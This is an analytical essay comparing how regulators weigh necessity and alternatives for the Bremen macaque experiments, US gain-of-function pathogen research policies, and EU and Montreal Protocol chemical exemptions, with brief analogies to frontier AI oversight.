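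The defenders' argument justifies basic research as a whole better than it justifies a particular experiment. Of a hundred projects, three might lead to treatments, and a funder could reasonably support all hundred without knowing which three. But the harm-benefit analysis applies to one project at a time. Every project would pass if a possible benefit were enough, and almost none would if the scientist had to show that a treatment was likely.

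German courts have looked for a position between these extremes in a long dispute over brain research on monkeys. In its latest order, Verwaltungsgericht Bremen (2026), Bremen's administrative court, held that basic research ranks neither above nor below applied research. The knowledge that basic research produces counts as a benefit, but research purely for its own sake cannot justify an animal experiment. It must have at least a possible use, though the scientist does not have to show that a clinical use is likely in the near future.

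The court then said a reviewer should consider which uses are conceivable, how much they would matter, how relevant the project is to them, what discoveries it has already produced and how long a practical benefit might take. If the project continues earlier work, the reviewer should also look at publications, citations, outside funding and the scientist's reputation.

This is stricter than accepting any conceivable use, and it gives the reviewer something to check. But citations and reputation show how much other scientists value the work, and many of those scientists may do similar experiments. A field could score well on these measures for decades without helping a patient. Past results also don't help the reviewer judge a young scientist's first project.

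### The Bremen macaques

Andreas Kreiter, the scientist in the Bremen dispute, has studied the brains of macaque monkeys at the city's university since 1997. Surgeons attach a holder to each monkey's skull and make openings for electrodes. The monkey then sits in a chair with its head held still and performs visual tasks while the electrodes record its brain activity. As part of the training, the researchers control how much the monkeys drink.

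The decision to stop his experiments began with politicians. In 2007, Bremen's parliament resolved to aim for an end to them when the current permit expired, and the governing parties put this in their coalition agreement (Raspé, 2016, *Zur Tierversuchsgenehmigung und deren gerichtlichen Überprüfbarkeit*). In 2008, the health authority refused a new permit.

The courts overturned the refusal. In 2012 Bremen's higher administrative court found that the experiments caused the monkeys at most moderate suffering. It rated the importance of the research as at least high, relying on a report that the authority itself had commissioned. The University of Bremen welcomed the ruling in *Macaque Experiments*, and the Federal Administrative Court let the ruling stand in January 2014.

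A central issue was who may judge the worth of research. Until 2021, German law required applicants only to give a scientifically reasoned account of why their experiments met the conditions, which left authorities little room to substitute their own judgement. *German Animal Welfare Act in breach with Directive 2010/63/EU* argued that this violated the directive. Germany has since changed the law, and the Bremen court now holds that judges can fully review a project's importance. An authority may therefore form its own view of the research, but must be able to defend it in court.

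Bremen's authority failed to do so with Kreiter's next application, filed in August 2023 for another five years of experiments with 16 macaques already in use and ten new ones. The university's animal welfare officer and the official advisory commission supported it, and the Federal Institute for Risk Assessment found no alternative method. The health minister refused the application anyway, saying the animals would suffer severely for little gain in knowledge.

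Verwaltungsgericht Bremen found serious faults in the evidence for this. The expert who had observed the monkeys worked for a group that wants to abolish animal experiments, so the court disregarded her report entirely. Another expert, the state's animal welfare commissioner, had devised a system that scored each animal on its worst burden, with extra points for repeated burdens. A score of seven or more meant severe suffering. The court accepted that the system could contribute to science, but it was new, and she had neither shown that other specialists accepted it nor fully explained how she awarded the points.

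The report on the value of the research was worse. Its author told the authority in advance that he had ethical concerns about such work, and officials replied that his concerns met with "open ears". After officials marked passages in his draft, he deleted his ethical objections from the final version. The authority did not give him two earlier reports that viewed the research more favourably. The court concluded that officials had helped to shape his report and that it was not enough on its own to justify the decision.

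By then the authority accepted that Kreiter had no alternative method. It suggested that scientists could study epilepsy better on model brains, but the court held that this was relevant only to the importance of his work. The alternatives test concerned the particular results he sought, which only experiments on macaques could produce. With the aim defined so narrowly, approval depended mostly on weighing the project's harms against its benefits.

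The court could not do that weighing because it lacked reliable evidence on either side. Instead, it compared the consequences of wrongly stopping the experiments with those of wrongly letting them continue. If they stopped, Kreiter would lose data, staff and funding that he could not recover, while most of the monkeys had already been through the worst surgery. In March 2026 the court therefore let him continue for the time being, but not operate on the ten new animals. The main case was still pending.

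Ärzte gegen Tierversuche's *Gericht erlaubt vorläufig Fortsetzung grausamer Affenversuche an der Uni Bremen* (2026) objected that the experiments should not be allowed to continue because evidence is missing, since the German constitution protects animals as well as research. The dispute is about the burden of proof. German law requires the authority to grant a permit if the conditions are met. The constitution guarantees freedom of research as a basic right, whereas animal protection has been a general aim of the state since 2002. In practice, an authority that wants to stop a running project needs good evidence, and the scientist may be able to continue while the courts wait for it. Bremen could still judge the research, but scientific freedom made a poorly supported refusal very hard to enforce.

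Swiss judges deferred more to the authorities in a similar case. In 2009 the Federal Supreme Court upheld a decision not to allow experiments on macaques, although specialists disagreed about whether the animals' suffering was severe. The court did not settle that question and saw no reason to overturn the health authority's assessment. The Swiss advisory commission had opposed the project, whereas Bremen's commission had supported Kreiter's.

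The Bremen experiments are due to end, but not because a reviewer found them unjustified. In December 2026 taz's *Ende der ungeliebten Affenforschung* reported that the university would stop primate research when Kreiter retires in spring 2030. The government had been trying to end the research since 2008 and had lost at least eight court cases.

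## Pathogen research that could cause a pandemic

In the years after 2017, the American officials who reviewed the riskiest research on viruses judged only four projects. The agencies funding the research decided which proposals reached them, whereas Europe's reviewers of animal experiments see every project.

Gain-of-function research gives an organism a new trait or strengthens one it already has. Much of it is harmless, such as altering bacteria to produce insulin. The dispute is about experiments that could make a pathogen spread more easily between people or make them sicker. Scientists do this work to learn which changes in wild viruses to watch for, and to prepare vaccines and drugs before a dangerous strain appears. But the experiments may create such a strain, which could escape from the laboratory, and the published results could help someone make it deliberately.

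### From ferrets to a funding pause

H5N1 is a bird flu that rarely infects people, but by 2011 it had killed more than half of those with confirmed infections. It did not spread easily from person to person. That year the public learned that two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had made versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, had funded both teams.

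The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), a panel that advises the US government, reviewed the experiments only after the teams had finished them, when the only question left was whether to publish. In December 2011 the board asked the journals to leave out details that would let others repeat the work. In March 2012 it changed its position and supported publishing revised versions, and both papers appeared that year. Meanwhile, flu researchers voluntarily stopped such experiments for about a year. In 2013 the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which includes NIH, began reviewing such proposals before funding them, at first only for H5N1.

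Laboratory mistakes in 2014 widened the concern. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention may have exposed dozens of staff to live anthrax, and it sent another laboratory a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. Workers also found forgotten vials of smallpox in a storage room on the NIH campus. These mistakes didn't involve gain-of-function research, but they showed that leading laboratories could lose control of dangerous pathogens. In October 2014 the White House paused new federal funding for gain-of-function work on influenza and on the coronaviruses that cause SARS and MERS.

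The government used the pause to work out permanent rules. Gryphon Scientific, an independent contractor, analysed the risks and benefits, the NSABB prepared recommendations, and the White House was then to lead the writing of a policy to replace the pause (NSABB, 2016). HHS adopted its framework in December 2017, and funding could resume.

### Eight criteria

The framework, called P3CO (short for "potential pandemic pathogen care and oversight"), applied to research that could be expected to create, transfer or use an enhanced pathogen, meaning one made more transmissible or more virulent in humans. Pathogens found in nature did not count as enhanced, however dangerous they were.

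A proposal first had to pass ordinary scientific review. If the funding agency then decided that the work fell under the framework, it sent the proposal to a group with expertise in areas such as biosafety, security, law and ethics. HHS lists eight criteria for the group's review:

- Independent experts have found the research scientifically sound.
- The pathogen is a credible source of a future human pandemic.
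- The potential benefits to society justify the potential risks.
- There are "no feasible, equally efficacious alternative methods" of answering the same question at lower risk.
- The scientist and the institution can work safely and respond quickly to accidents and security breaches.
- The researchers can be expected to communicate their results responsibly.
- The type of grant allows officials to manage the risks and oversee the work throughout.
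- The research is ethically justifiable.

A safety review could include the criteria on laboratories, communication and oversight. P3CO was also a necessity review because it called for weighing harms against benefits and checking for alternatives.

The requirement for a credible pandemic threat makes sense, even though it seems to favour the most dangerous subjects, because research on an implausible virus would create a risk without preparing anyone for a real pandemic.

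The criterion on justified risk sets no threshold and no scale for comparing risks with benefits. Reviewers of animal experiments have the same difficulty, but they know that the animals will suffer. In pathogen research, the main harm is an accident that will probably never happen but could kill millions of people.

A project can pass the alternatives test even if a safer method would provide most of the useful information. In a hypothetical example, a scientist wants to know which mutations would let a bird flu spread through the air between mammals, and plans to create such a virus. A colleague suggests putting the mutated surface proteins on a harmless virus that cannot reproduce. This would show whether the proteins attach to human cells, but not whether the complete virus spreads through the air. The safer method is therefore not "equally efficacious", so the original plan passes the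 test.

Reviewers could still refuse the project after weighing its risks against its benefits. They would need to ask how much more researchers could learn from the live virus than from the safer experiment. If the difference is small, it might not justify the risk.

In 2022, a working group of the advisory board proposed a stricter test in NSABB's *Preliminary Draft Findings & Recommendations*. Research would pass only if there were no "scientifically sound alternative ways of obtaining the benefits sought" at lower risk. An alternative would no longer have to be as good as the proposed research, and it could be a different kind of project. If the benefit is protection from a flu pandemic, reviewers could consider closer monitoring of poultry farms or work on a broader vaccine, although neither would answer the scientist's question. By contrast, the Bremen court in the macaque case considered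 only methods that could produce the particular results the scientist wanted.

The working group also wanted reviewers to confirm that scientists had removed every risk unnecessary for answering an important question. It argued that these changes would make the policy consistent with the Belmont Report on research ethics.

### Four decisions

HHS has published a short account of all four reviews. Two of the projects had passed scientific review in 2013 and received funding. One was about how H7N9, another bird flu, might spread through the air, and the other about how bird flu viruses pass between mammals. When the pause began in 2014, their money went to other research under the same grants. The National Institute of Allergy and Infectious Diseases (NIAID), the part of NIH that funded them, referred both to the review group in 2018.

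The group found both projects acceptable if the scientists made changes to increase the benefits and reduce the risks, and NIAID released the money in 2019. HHS reports that no equally effective but less risky method existed for either project, but it does not name the alternatives the group considered, so outsiders cannot check this conclusion.

In 2019, NIAID referred a third project, from a network of influenza research centres. NIAID funded the parts of it that did not involve enhanced pathogens. A fourth project, referred in 2024, consisted mainly of work on enhanced pathogens and received no funding. HHS does not publish proposals it has not funded, so other scientists cannot learn from this refusal what the group considers unacceptable.

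HHS has given two accounts of the 2019 decision. According to the current one, the review group found the enhanced-pathogen work unacceptable as proposed. According to the older one, the group accepted some of that work with extra safeguards, and NIAID, the funder, then chose to spend all the money on approaches that did not need enhanced pathogens. If the older account is right, NIAID was stricter than the review group, which completely rejected the enhanced-pathogen work in only one of four projects.

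According to the current account, the group turned down such work in two of its four cases. UK ministers refused a much smaller share of radiation practices, as did German authorities of animal experiments. But four cases are too few for a meaningful approval rate. The group also saw only projects that the funder considered unusually dangerous, so it would be expected to refuse a larger share than a body that reviews everything.

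### Who decides what the reviewers see

Under P3CO, the review group could not choose its own cases. The funding agency had to refer a project only if the agency itself determined that the project was "reasonably anticipated" to involve an enhanced pathogen. An agency that had already found a proposal scientifically valuable had little reason to look for grounds to delay it, and it knew that a referral could stop its own project.

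U.S. Right to Know's *NIH committee green-lighted Wuhan coronavirus experiments despite concerns, emails show* describes how informal such screening could be. In 2016, during the pause, a committee of NIH scientists considered a proposal for coronavirus experiments at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. According to the article, they discussed whether the proposal needed closer scrutiny but relied on assumptions and let it proceed. This is limited evidence about the P3CO framework, because U.S. Right to Know is a campaign group and the episode predates P3CO. But it shows the funder's own staff deciding whether a project needed more scrutiny.

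Nobody knows how many more projects the agencies should have referred, because no outside body checked the ones they kept. Their control over referral probably kept the number down, but it was not the only reason. The 2022 draft found that the definitions were too narrow because they left out pathogens that were not "likely highly virulent". A modified virus that killed 0.3% of the people it infected might not qualify, yet it would kill six million if it infected two billion. (These figures are invented.)

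The policy also excluded some work on disease surveillance and vaccines, and NSABB warned that agencies could read this as a blanket exemption. If they did, two laboratories could create the same virus and only one would face review, because the other was developing a vaccine. The working group wanted reviewers to judge an experiment by what it could produce rather than by its purpose.

In its draft, the working group was less critical of the review group, which it thought had the right expertise, and placed more of the blame on the earlier stages. HHS had never given its funding agencies a directive on how to apply the framework, and scientists had no clear guidance on what research counted or how long a review would take. Some scientists may have avoided the field, which would also have reduced the number of referrals. The working group recommended clearer instructions and a published summary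 of the main reasons for each decision.

A frontier AI developer would have similar control over referral if it could decide for itself whether its next model was dangerous enough to need review.

### The 2026 policy

In May 2024 the White House published a broader policy, due to take effect on 6 May 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Oversight of Laboratory Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). On 5 May 2025, President Trump signed an executive order that called for a replacement and suspended federal funding for potentially dangerous gain-of-function research in the meantime. In June, NIH issued its own notice on ending or suspending such research, according to the University of Maine's *Biosafety* (2025).

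The replacement is the U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (20 July 2026). Its premise is that the benefits of some research never outweigh the risks, and it bars federal funding for "dangerous gain-of-function research". It also restricts research abroad, including any in countries that the government lists as a concern. As with the UK's ban on radioactive toys, the government has decided about a whole category, so nobody has to justify refusing a particular project.

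Research is in this category if it has, aims for or carries a substantial risk of any of seven outcomes, and could seriously damage society, for instance by causing an outbreak that overwhelms hospitals. The outcomes are:

- making a pathogen more harmful
- weakening immunity or the effect of a vaccine
- making the pathogen resist treatment or escape detection
- making it more stable or easier to spread
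- changing which species or tissues it can infect
- making people, animals or plants more susceptible to it
- recreating an extinct or eradicated pathogen

A separate category, "potential" dangerous gain-of-function research, covers work that could lead to one of these outcomes and to serious damage. Research falls into this category only if scientists with relevant expertise would expect the outcome "with a non-trivial likelihood", so a remote theoretical possibility is not enough. The government can fund this research only after a review.

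Suppose a virologist has a promising new drug against H5N1 and wants to know whether the virus could become resistant to it. She plans to grow the virus in low doses of the drug and look for mutations. Companies run tests like this on new antiviral drugs, but hers could produce a virus that resists treatment, which is on the list.

Before applying for a federal grant, she has to state in writing whether her project meets either definition. If she thinks it may, she and a review panel set up by her university carry out an initial risk-benefit analysis. The panel needs at least five members with relevant scientific expertise and no conflict of interest in the project. A university official certifies that the application is accurate.

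The funding agency checks her statement and looks for risks that she and the university missed. If the agency is considering funding the project, she and the panel must prepare a full risk-benefit assessment and a plan to reduce the risks. The plan has to change the experiment so that it does not become dangerous gain-of-function research. For example, she might use a weakened strain that cannot cause an outbreak.

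The agency sends these documents to the Independent Third-Party Review Body, a single body for the whole federal government. The review body should make a recommendation within 90 days where practicable. Agency heads can request a faster review if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the work is either critical to national security or needed to respond to a declared health or agricultural emergency. The faster review should take at most 30 days.

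If the project receives funding, the university's panel checks at least once a year that the virologist is following the plan. If the work turns out to meet the prohibited definition, she must stop immediately and report it within 24 hours. A scientist or university that breaks the rules can lose current federal funding and be barred from receiving more for up to five years.

The new body has two ways to correct a weakness of P3CO. Each year it may audit a random sample of up to 25% of the statements in which scientists said that the rules did not apply to their projects. But there is no minimum, so it could meet the rule without auditing anything. It must also publish a yearly report on its recommendations, though it can leave out sensitive information.

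### What the new body can decide

The Independent Third-Party Review Body is not fully independent. Federal funding agencies set it up, and its members include government officials. It has to disclose its members' names and confirm that they have no conflicts of interest. But it only makes recommendations, and the agency that wants to fund a project makes the final decision.

The new body also has a narrower task than the P3CO group, which could approve the creation of a dangerous virus if the benefits were great enough and no safer method would work as well. The new body has to check that a project falls outside the definition of prohibited research. If the virologist's experiment is dangerous gain-of-function research, the government cannot fund it.

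The body still receives the full risk-benefit assessment, and under a footnote to the definition, reviewers are to weigh the possible benefits of research that contributes to medical countermeasures, such as drugs and vaccines, against the harm to society. The virologist could cite the footnote to argue that her experiment is not prohibited. Whether an experiment counts as dangerous may therefore depend partly on its benefits, which makes the boundary harder to predict.

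The policy does not expressly require a check for safer alternatives. It requires scientists to modify a risky experiment, but only enough to keep it out of the prohibited category. A project could pass even if another method would give the same result at a tenth of the risk. The body writes its own charter and criteria, so it could add such a check.

It is unclear whether the body exists yet. The agencies had until 18 October 2026, 90 days, to establish it. They do not appear to have publicly announced the body, its charter or its criteria, though they could have set it up without an announcement. According to *New Government-wide Policy on High-Risk Life Science Research* (Cobb, 2026), projects flagged under NIH's 2025 notice stay suspended until the agencies complete their guidance and review arrangements. For the scientists running those projects, the lack of a reviewer has the same effect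 as a refusal. The Bremen court, by contrast, let most of the macaque research continue in the meantime.

### Research without federal money

Almost all these rules depend on federal funding. The Congressional Research Service found that US biosafety policies generally do not cover privately funded research. The main exception is the Federal Select Agent Program, which applies by law regardless of who funds the work. Laboratories that hold listed pathogens or toxins must register, and staff with access to them need background checks.

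The 2026 policy goes a little further by requiring any university that takes federal money for life sciences to look for risky work funded by others and report it to its main federal funder each year. But the funding ban does not stop that work. A company with no federal funding is only "strongly encouraged" to have similar oversight, although ignoring this advice could affect its chances of receiving federal grants or contracts later. The U.S. government acknowledges that it would need new legislation to stop all dangerous gain-of-function research.

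The ban also does not cover purely computational work unless it involves a foreign organisation or person of concern. A scientist may therefore use software to design a more dangerous virus, but cannot receive federal money to build it if that work would meet the definition of prohibited research.

The molecular biologist Alina Chan wants a regulator that also covers privately funded research. In a New York Times essay quoted in The Defender's *New York Times Publishes Op-Ed Calling for Stronger Oversight of Gain-of-Function Research*, she called for a binding standard set by "someone other than the researchers doing the work and the agencies paying for it". Rules tied to public grants would be even weaker for frontier AI, because companies fund most of their training runs privately.

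### A board with the power to refuse

The U.S. Senate's *Risky Research Review Act* (2025) would give the decision to an independent agency, the Life Sciences Research Security Board. Senators Rand Paul (Republican) and Gary Peters (Democrat) introduced the bill in March 2025, and a Senate committee approved it that September without changes.

The president would appoint nine members: five life scientists, two national security experts, one biosafety expert and an executive director, who would need Senate confirmation. Nobody who had been a federal employee in the previous three years could join. The president could remove members only for reasons such as neglect of duty. Agency staff could not try to influence decisions on research that their agency funds.

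No federal agency could fund high-risk research without the board's approval. The board would have 120 days to decide by majority vote, and could set minimum safety and security measures. It would also have the final say on which research counted as high-risk.

The bill would largely end funders' control over which proposals are referred for review. Agencies would have to notify the board at least 30 days before awarding any life sciences funding, and the board could call in a proposal that nobody had labelled risky. But it could examine only a small share of proposals. The bill allows up to 25 staff besides the director and authorises $30 million a year, while NIH alone funds tens of thousands of grants. So the board would still depend on applicants to describe their research honestly, though they would have to do so under penalty of perjury.

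The bill includes both parts of a necessity review. The board would consider whether the benefits outweigh the risks and whether "procedures posing lower risks" could produce the same benefits. Like the 2022 draft, the bill judges alternatives by whether they produce the same benefits rather than whether they answer the scientist's question. But it lists eleven considerations and makes none of them decisive, so the board could approve a project even after finding a safer way to get the same benefits.

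Like the other rules, the bill covers only federally funded research. The board could refuse a university's grant application, but could not stop a company from doing the same experiment with its own money.

### Vague definitions and slow reviews

Scientists disagree about whether the 2026 policy is too strict, and some think its wording makes this impossible to judge. Marc Lipsitch, an epidemiologist who has long argued for tighter controls, said officials could apply it in ways that range "from too permissive to too restrictive", according to SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026). Another critic thought it was meant to discourage any infectious disease research.

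The policy gives scientists good reasons to be cautious. Mondaq's *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, a legal summary, explains that institutions must check all their life sciences research, not only work they already consider dangerous. They also risk claims under the False Claims Act, which penalises people who obtain government money through false statements. A virologist who is unsure about her project might send it for review and accept the delay, or choose a safer subject. If that subject is less useful, the public loses out, and the loss won't appear in any record of refused projects.

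One defence of broad definitions is that narrow ones failed. P3CO missed viruses that spread easily but kill few of the people they infect, and a list of named pathogens cannot include one that nobody has made yet. A definition based on outcomes covers both. That benefit justifies some uncertainty, which reviewers can reduce. RAND's *A Standardized Framework for Assessing High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) recommends that agencies adopt objective, published criteria for deciding what counts as dangerous gain-of-function research. Summaries of past decisions, which the advisory board's working group suggested for P3CO, would also help.

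The objection about delay is strongest when a disease is already spreading, because a study that arrives three months late may be useless. The 30-day route is meant for such cases. The Senate bill would go further by letting an agency temporarily fund emergency research if the board had not decided on it within 15 days. This would protect urgent work, but it could also allow a dangerous experiment to begin before the board had finished reviewing it.

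For ordinary projects, 90 days is short compared with the years a grant may last, although it would be a long time between releases of AI models. The two projects that P3CO approved waited much longer. They lost their gain-of-function funding in 2014 and got it back in 2019. The review took only about a year of that, and most of the delay came from the three years the government took to write the rules. Projects suspended in 2025 have had a similar wait, and the 90-day target cannot help them until there is a body to review them.

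## Hazardous chemicals: exemptions for essential uses

Under the 2026 American policy on pathogens, a scientist whose experiment counts as dangerous gain-of-function research cannot apply for an exemption. The Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty that protects the ozone layer, also starts from a ban, but it lets countries apply for exemptions. Developed countries had to stop producing chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), gases once common in fridges and spray cans, by 1996, and developing countries by 2010.

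The United Nations Environment Programme's *Decision IV/25*, which the treaty's member countries adopted in 1992, sets the test for an exemption. A use is essential only if it is "necessary for the health, safety or is critical for the functioning of society", which includes cultural and intellectual life. There must also be no technically and economically feasible alternative that is acceptable for health and the environment.

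A use has to meet both conditions. Using CFCs in hairspray would not qualify even if no other gas worked as well, because society can function without hairspray. Vaccine fridges meet a need, but using CFCs in them would not qualify either, because other coolants work.

Even for an essential use, a country may produce more of the chemical only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce their use and emissions, and if existing or recycled stocks are not enough. The parties therefore review both whether a use is essential and how much of the chemical it requires.

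### Inhalers

Many people with asthma used inhalers in which a CFC propelled the drug into their lungs. China still wanted CFCs for these inhalers after 2010. Its manufacturers could not apply themselves, because only a government can nominate a use. The government must do so at least nine months before the parties' yearly meeting.

The Technology and Economic Assessment Panel, the parties' expert advisory group, then studies the nomination with its medical committee. It recommends how much of the chemical to allow and for how long, and considers existing stocks, ways to cut emissions and ways to bring alternatives into use sooner. Its report is due three months before the meeting. A working group open to all parties discusses the report, and the parties then decide, in practice by consensus. The government that wants the exemption therefore needs the agreement of countries that gain nothing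 from it. In Britain, by contrast, one minister decides whether a reactor backed by another minister is justified.

In October 2013 the Parties to the Montreal Protocol decided on exemptions for 2014 and restated that CFC inhalers do not qualify as essential if feasible alternatives are available. They allowed China 235 tonnes of CFCs for inhalers, down from about 970 tonnes in 2010. China received 183 tonnes for 2015, the last year in which the parties allowed CFCs for inhalers.

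The need for asthma treatment did not change in those years, but the exemptions shrank because companies developed inhalers that used dry powder or other gases, and the parties could consider each new product at their next yearly decision. A permanent exemption in 2010 would have given manufacturers little reason to switch. Many of the replacement gases were hydrofluorocarbons, which do not deplete the ozone layer but do warm the climate, and in 2016 the parties agreed to cut those too.

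The parties apply a looser test to methyl bromide, a gas that farmers used to kill pests in soil. A government can argue that losing it would significantly disrupt a market, without having to show that society needs the crop. American exemptions still fell from about 9,550 tonnes in 2005 to under 400 tonnes in 2015. The frequent renewal of exemptions may therefore have mattered as much as a strict definition of need.

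### Authorisation under REACH

REACH, the European Union's main chemicals regulation, adopted in 2006, has a similar procedure for some "substances of very high concern", such as those that cause cancer or damage fertility. Once the European Commission, the EU's executive, puts a substance on the authorisation list, companies may not sell or use it after a set date without a permit. *Commission v Sweden* (2021), a judgment of the EU's Court of Justice, sets out the two ways to get a permit.

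Article 60(2) of REACH sets out a safety review, under which the Commission must grant a permit if the applicant shows that the risk is adequately controlled. For many substances, though, scientists cannot establish a safe level of exposure, and the applicant must then use Article 60(4). It has to show that the socio-economic benefits outweigh the risk, and there must be no suitable alternative. This necessity review applies only to uses that fail the safety review. Radiation protection reviews necessity first, so a harmless but pointless use could get a permit under REACH but fail the justification test for radiation.

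Suppose a company wants to keep using a carcinogen to coat aircraft bolts. It submits an analysis of alternatives, which covers the risks of other coatings, whether they would work, what they would cost and what research the company is doing. The European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) then invites others to describe alternatives. Rival manufacturers have good reason to reply, because they could gain customers if the company is refused permission.

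Two committees of independent experts advise the Commission. The Committee for Risk Assessment examines the danger to health and the environment. It might find that the coating would cause one extra cancer among the workers every 50 years. The Committee for Socio-economic Analysis examines the benefits and alternatives. If each cancer is assumed to cost €5 million, the expected harm is €100,000 a year. If a refusal would close a production line worth €2 million a year, the benefits of allowing the coating are 20 times the expected harm.

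The €2 million figure depends on the baseline. If another European company would take over the orders using a safer coating, most of the money would go to that company instead of being lost. That would also be evidence that a suitable alternative exists. When few workers are exposed, the economic benefits will often exceed the expected harm, so the outcome is likely to depend on the alternatives test.

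The Commission drafts a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, and the REACH Committee, made up of member state representatives, must approve it. Each permit has a review period, and the holder must submit a new report to keep the permit after that period ends. A permit for a frontier model could likewise expire unless its holder submitted a new report.

An expiry date has little effect if officials keep postponing it. In 2026 the Commission extended many permits for chromium compounds to 1 July 2030, according to the compliance service CDX.

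### Few refusals and long delays

The European Ombudsman, who investigates poor administration by EU bodies, issued the *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances* (2025) after an inquiry into how the Commission handles applications. The Commission told the Ombudsman that the two committees had given positive opinions on almost all the applications processed so far. To show it was willing to refuse, it named seven cases in which it had proposed a refusal. Two of those applicants withdrew before a decision. *EU court closes door* (2021), from IPEN, a network that campaigns against toxic chemicals, claimed that almost none of nearly 200 applications had failed.

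Companies have years between the listing of a substance and its ban, and those that can easily switch to another substance in that time do not need to apply. The list may therefore have ended many unnecessary uses that are not counted in the approval rate.

A company that applies in time can benefit even if its application fails, because it may continue using the substance until the Commission decides. The Commission has three months by law to draft a decision after receiving the committees' opinions, but the Ombudsman found that it took 14.5 months on average. Discussions among the member states could add months or years. The Ombudsman could not rule out that some companies deliberately submitted incomplete applications to gain time, and recommended that the Commission promptly dismiss any that lacked sufficient information.

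The Commission blamed an unexpected flood of applications, disagreements between member states and the work of applying new court rulings. It also feared that companies would sue if it refused permits that its own expert committees had supported. It now prefers to restrict substances directly, because this doesn't require separate applications from companies. It has also become more cautious about adding substances to the authorisation list.

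Delay hurt the American virologists, whose projects stopped while they waited. Under REACH, the applicant formally has the burden of proof, but delay leaves workers and the public at risk until the Commission decides.

### The lead chromate case

Lead chromates are bright, durable yellow and red pigments. Manufacturers used them in paint for cranes, steel bridges, warning signs and road markings. They can cause cancer and harm reproduction, and the EU required a permit for them from 21 May 2015.

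In November 2013 a supplier, DCC Maastricht, applied to sell two of these pigments for six uses. Other paint producers told ECHA that safer pigments were available, but the socio-economic committee concluded that no suitable alternative existed. Twenty-three member states voted for the Commission's draft permit, three voted against, including Sweden, and two abstained. During the discussions, two member states and Norway had said that nobody used these pigments for yellow road markings on their territory, and one of those member states had banned that use 20 years earlier.

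The Commission granted the permit in September 2016, with yearly limits of 2,100 tonnes for the yellow pigment and 900 tonnes for the red. The permit covered only cases where no other substance could perform well enough. By June 2017, the supplier's customers also had to send ECHA detailed proof that they needed the pigments.

Sweden challenged the permit in *Sweden v Commission* (case T-837/16), and in March 2019 the EU's General Court annulled it. The court held that if it is still uncertain whether alternatives are available, the applicant has not met its burden of proof and the Commission must refuse the permit.

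The Commission appealed. It accepted that the applicant had to prove there were no alternatives, but argued that the court had demanded impossible proof, because new information can overturn any scientific assessment. This concern is reasonable, since an applicant who has tested ten other pigments still cannot prove that no other pigment would work.

The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, rejected the appeal in February 2021 (case C-389/19 P). It said the applicant did not have to prove the point with absolute certainty. The Commission could grant a permit despite negligible uncertainty if it had examined the matter in detail and checked enough reliable information, but it had not done so here. It asked customers for proof after granting the permit, which showed that it still did not know whether they needed the pigments. Limiting the permit to necessary uses did not fix this, because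 the law already imposed that condition.

The Commission also argued that it was free to decide how much loss of performance was acceptable, and that it had decided to accept none. The court replied that a threshold of zero loss would be unlawful because it would defeat the law's purpose of replacing dangerous substances. If a safer paint had to match the old one in every respect, a carcinogenic paint could stay on the market just because the safer one was a slightly duller yellow. The alternatives test in P3CO, the earlier American framework for pathogen research, had the same weakness.

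A company that cannot yet use an alternative available to others can still get a permit, but it must submit a plan for switching. *Translating the judgment on lead chromate authorisation into action* (2019), by the environmental law group ClientEarth, interprets the 2019 ruling as requiring the plan to include a timetable and to be based on more than the applicant's own view.

In March 2022 the Commission refused permission for four of the six uses. The other two had already lost their authorisation because the company had not submitted the required review report by 2019. In its *Commission Implementing Decision of 17.3.2022* (2022), the European Commission disagreed with its socio-economic committee, noting that companies in some member states had managed without these pigments for decades. The applicant lost because it had not proved that suitable alternatives were lacking, although the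 Commission did not find that one definitely existed for every use. The Commission therefore did not need to weigh the economic benefits against the risk.

Uncertainty led to a refusal here, although it had helped the applicant in the dispute over Bremen's macaques. But the pigment supplier gained time, because the refusal came more than eight years after it applied and almost seven years after the ban was due to begin. Annulling the permit would have removed its tonnage limits, because the company could have used its right to continue while its application was pending. The Court of Justice therefore kept the permit's effects in place until the Commission made a new decision.

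A strict alternatives test can reward companies that invest early in safer products. Anne-Marie Vass, an official at the Swedish Chemicals Agency, said in the agency's *The Court of Justice of the European Union supports Sweden* (2019) that it should pay to take the lead in replacing hazardous substances. If the Commission had kept approving lead chromates because they were slightly brighter, producers of safer pigments would still have had to compete with them.

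The courts have since applied similar reasoning to chromium trioxide, a carcinogen that manufacturers use to give metal a hard or shiny coating. The European Parliament challenged a 2020 permit for it, arguing that the Commission had not properly assessed the alternatives or the balance of benefits and risks, according to Agence Europe's *Advocate General of EU Court of Justice proposes annulling partial authorisation*. The Court of Justice annulled the permit in April 2023 (case C-144/21). The ruling went further than the pigment case by showing that an applicant can also fail by leaving too much uncertainty about the risk.

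Use of chromium trioxide continued after the ruling. The court left the permit in effect for up to a year, and when that year ended without a new decision from the European Commission, the transitional rules for pending applications applied again.

### Europe's essential-use criteria

In April 2024 the European Commission published criteria for deciding which uses of the most harmful chemicals are essential. Agence Europe's *European Commission defines concept of “essential uses” of harmful chemical substances* reports that a use must be either necessary for health or safety or critical for the functioning of society, and must have no acceptable alternative. These criteria are close to the Montreal Protocol's 1992 test.

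The 2024 criteria differ from Article 60(4) of REACH, under which a use can qualify because it is profitable. For example, a factory that puts a decorative chrome finish on car badges could receive a permit under REACH if it would lose €2 million a year without the finish, the expected harm to its workers is valued at only €100,000, and no other finish is suitable. The factory would probably fail the 2024 criteria, however large its profits, because society can function without decorative chrome on car badges.

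The Commission wanted companies to phase out non-essential uses faster but have more time for essential ones, according to Bergeson & Campbell's *EC Communication Defines Principles on Limiting Most Harmful Chemicals to Essential Uses*. But as the law firm Fieldfisher explains in *Commission communication on essential use*, the criteria are not binding, and legislators would have to write them into laws on particular products and substances.

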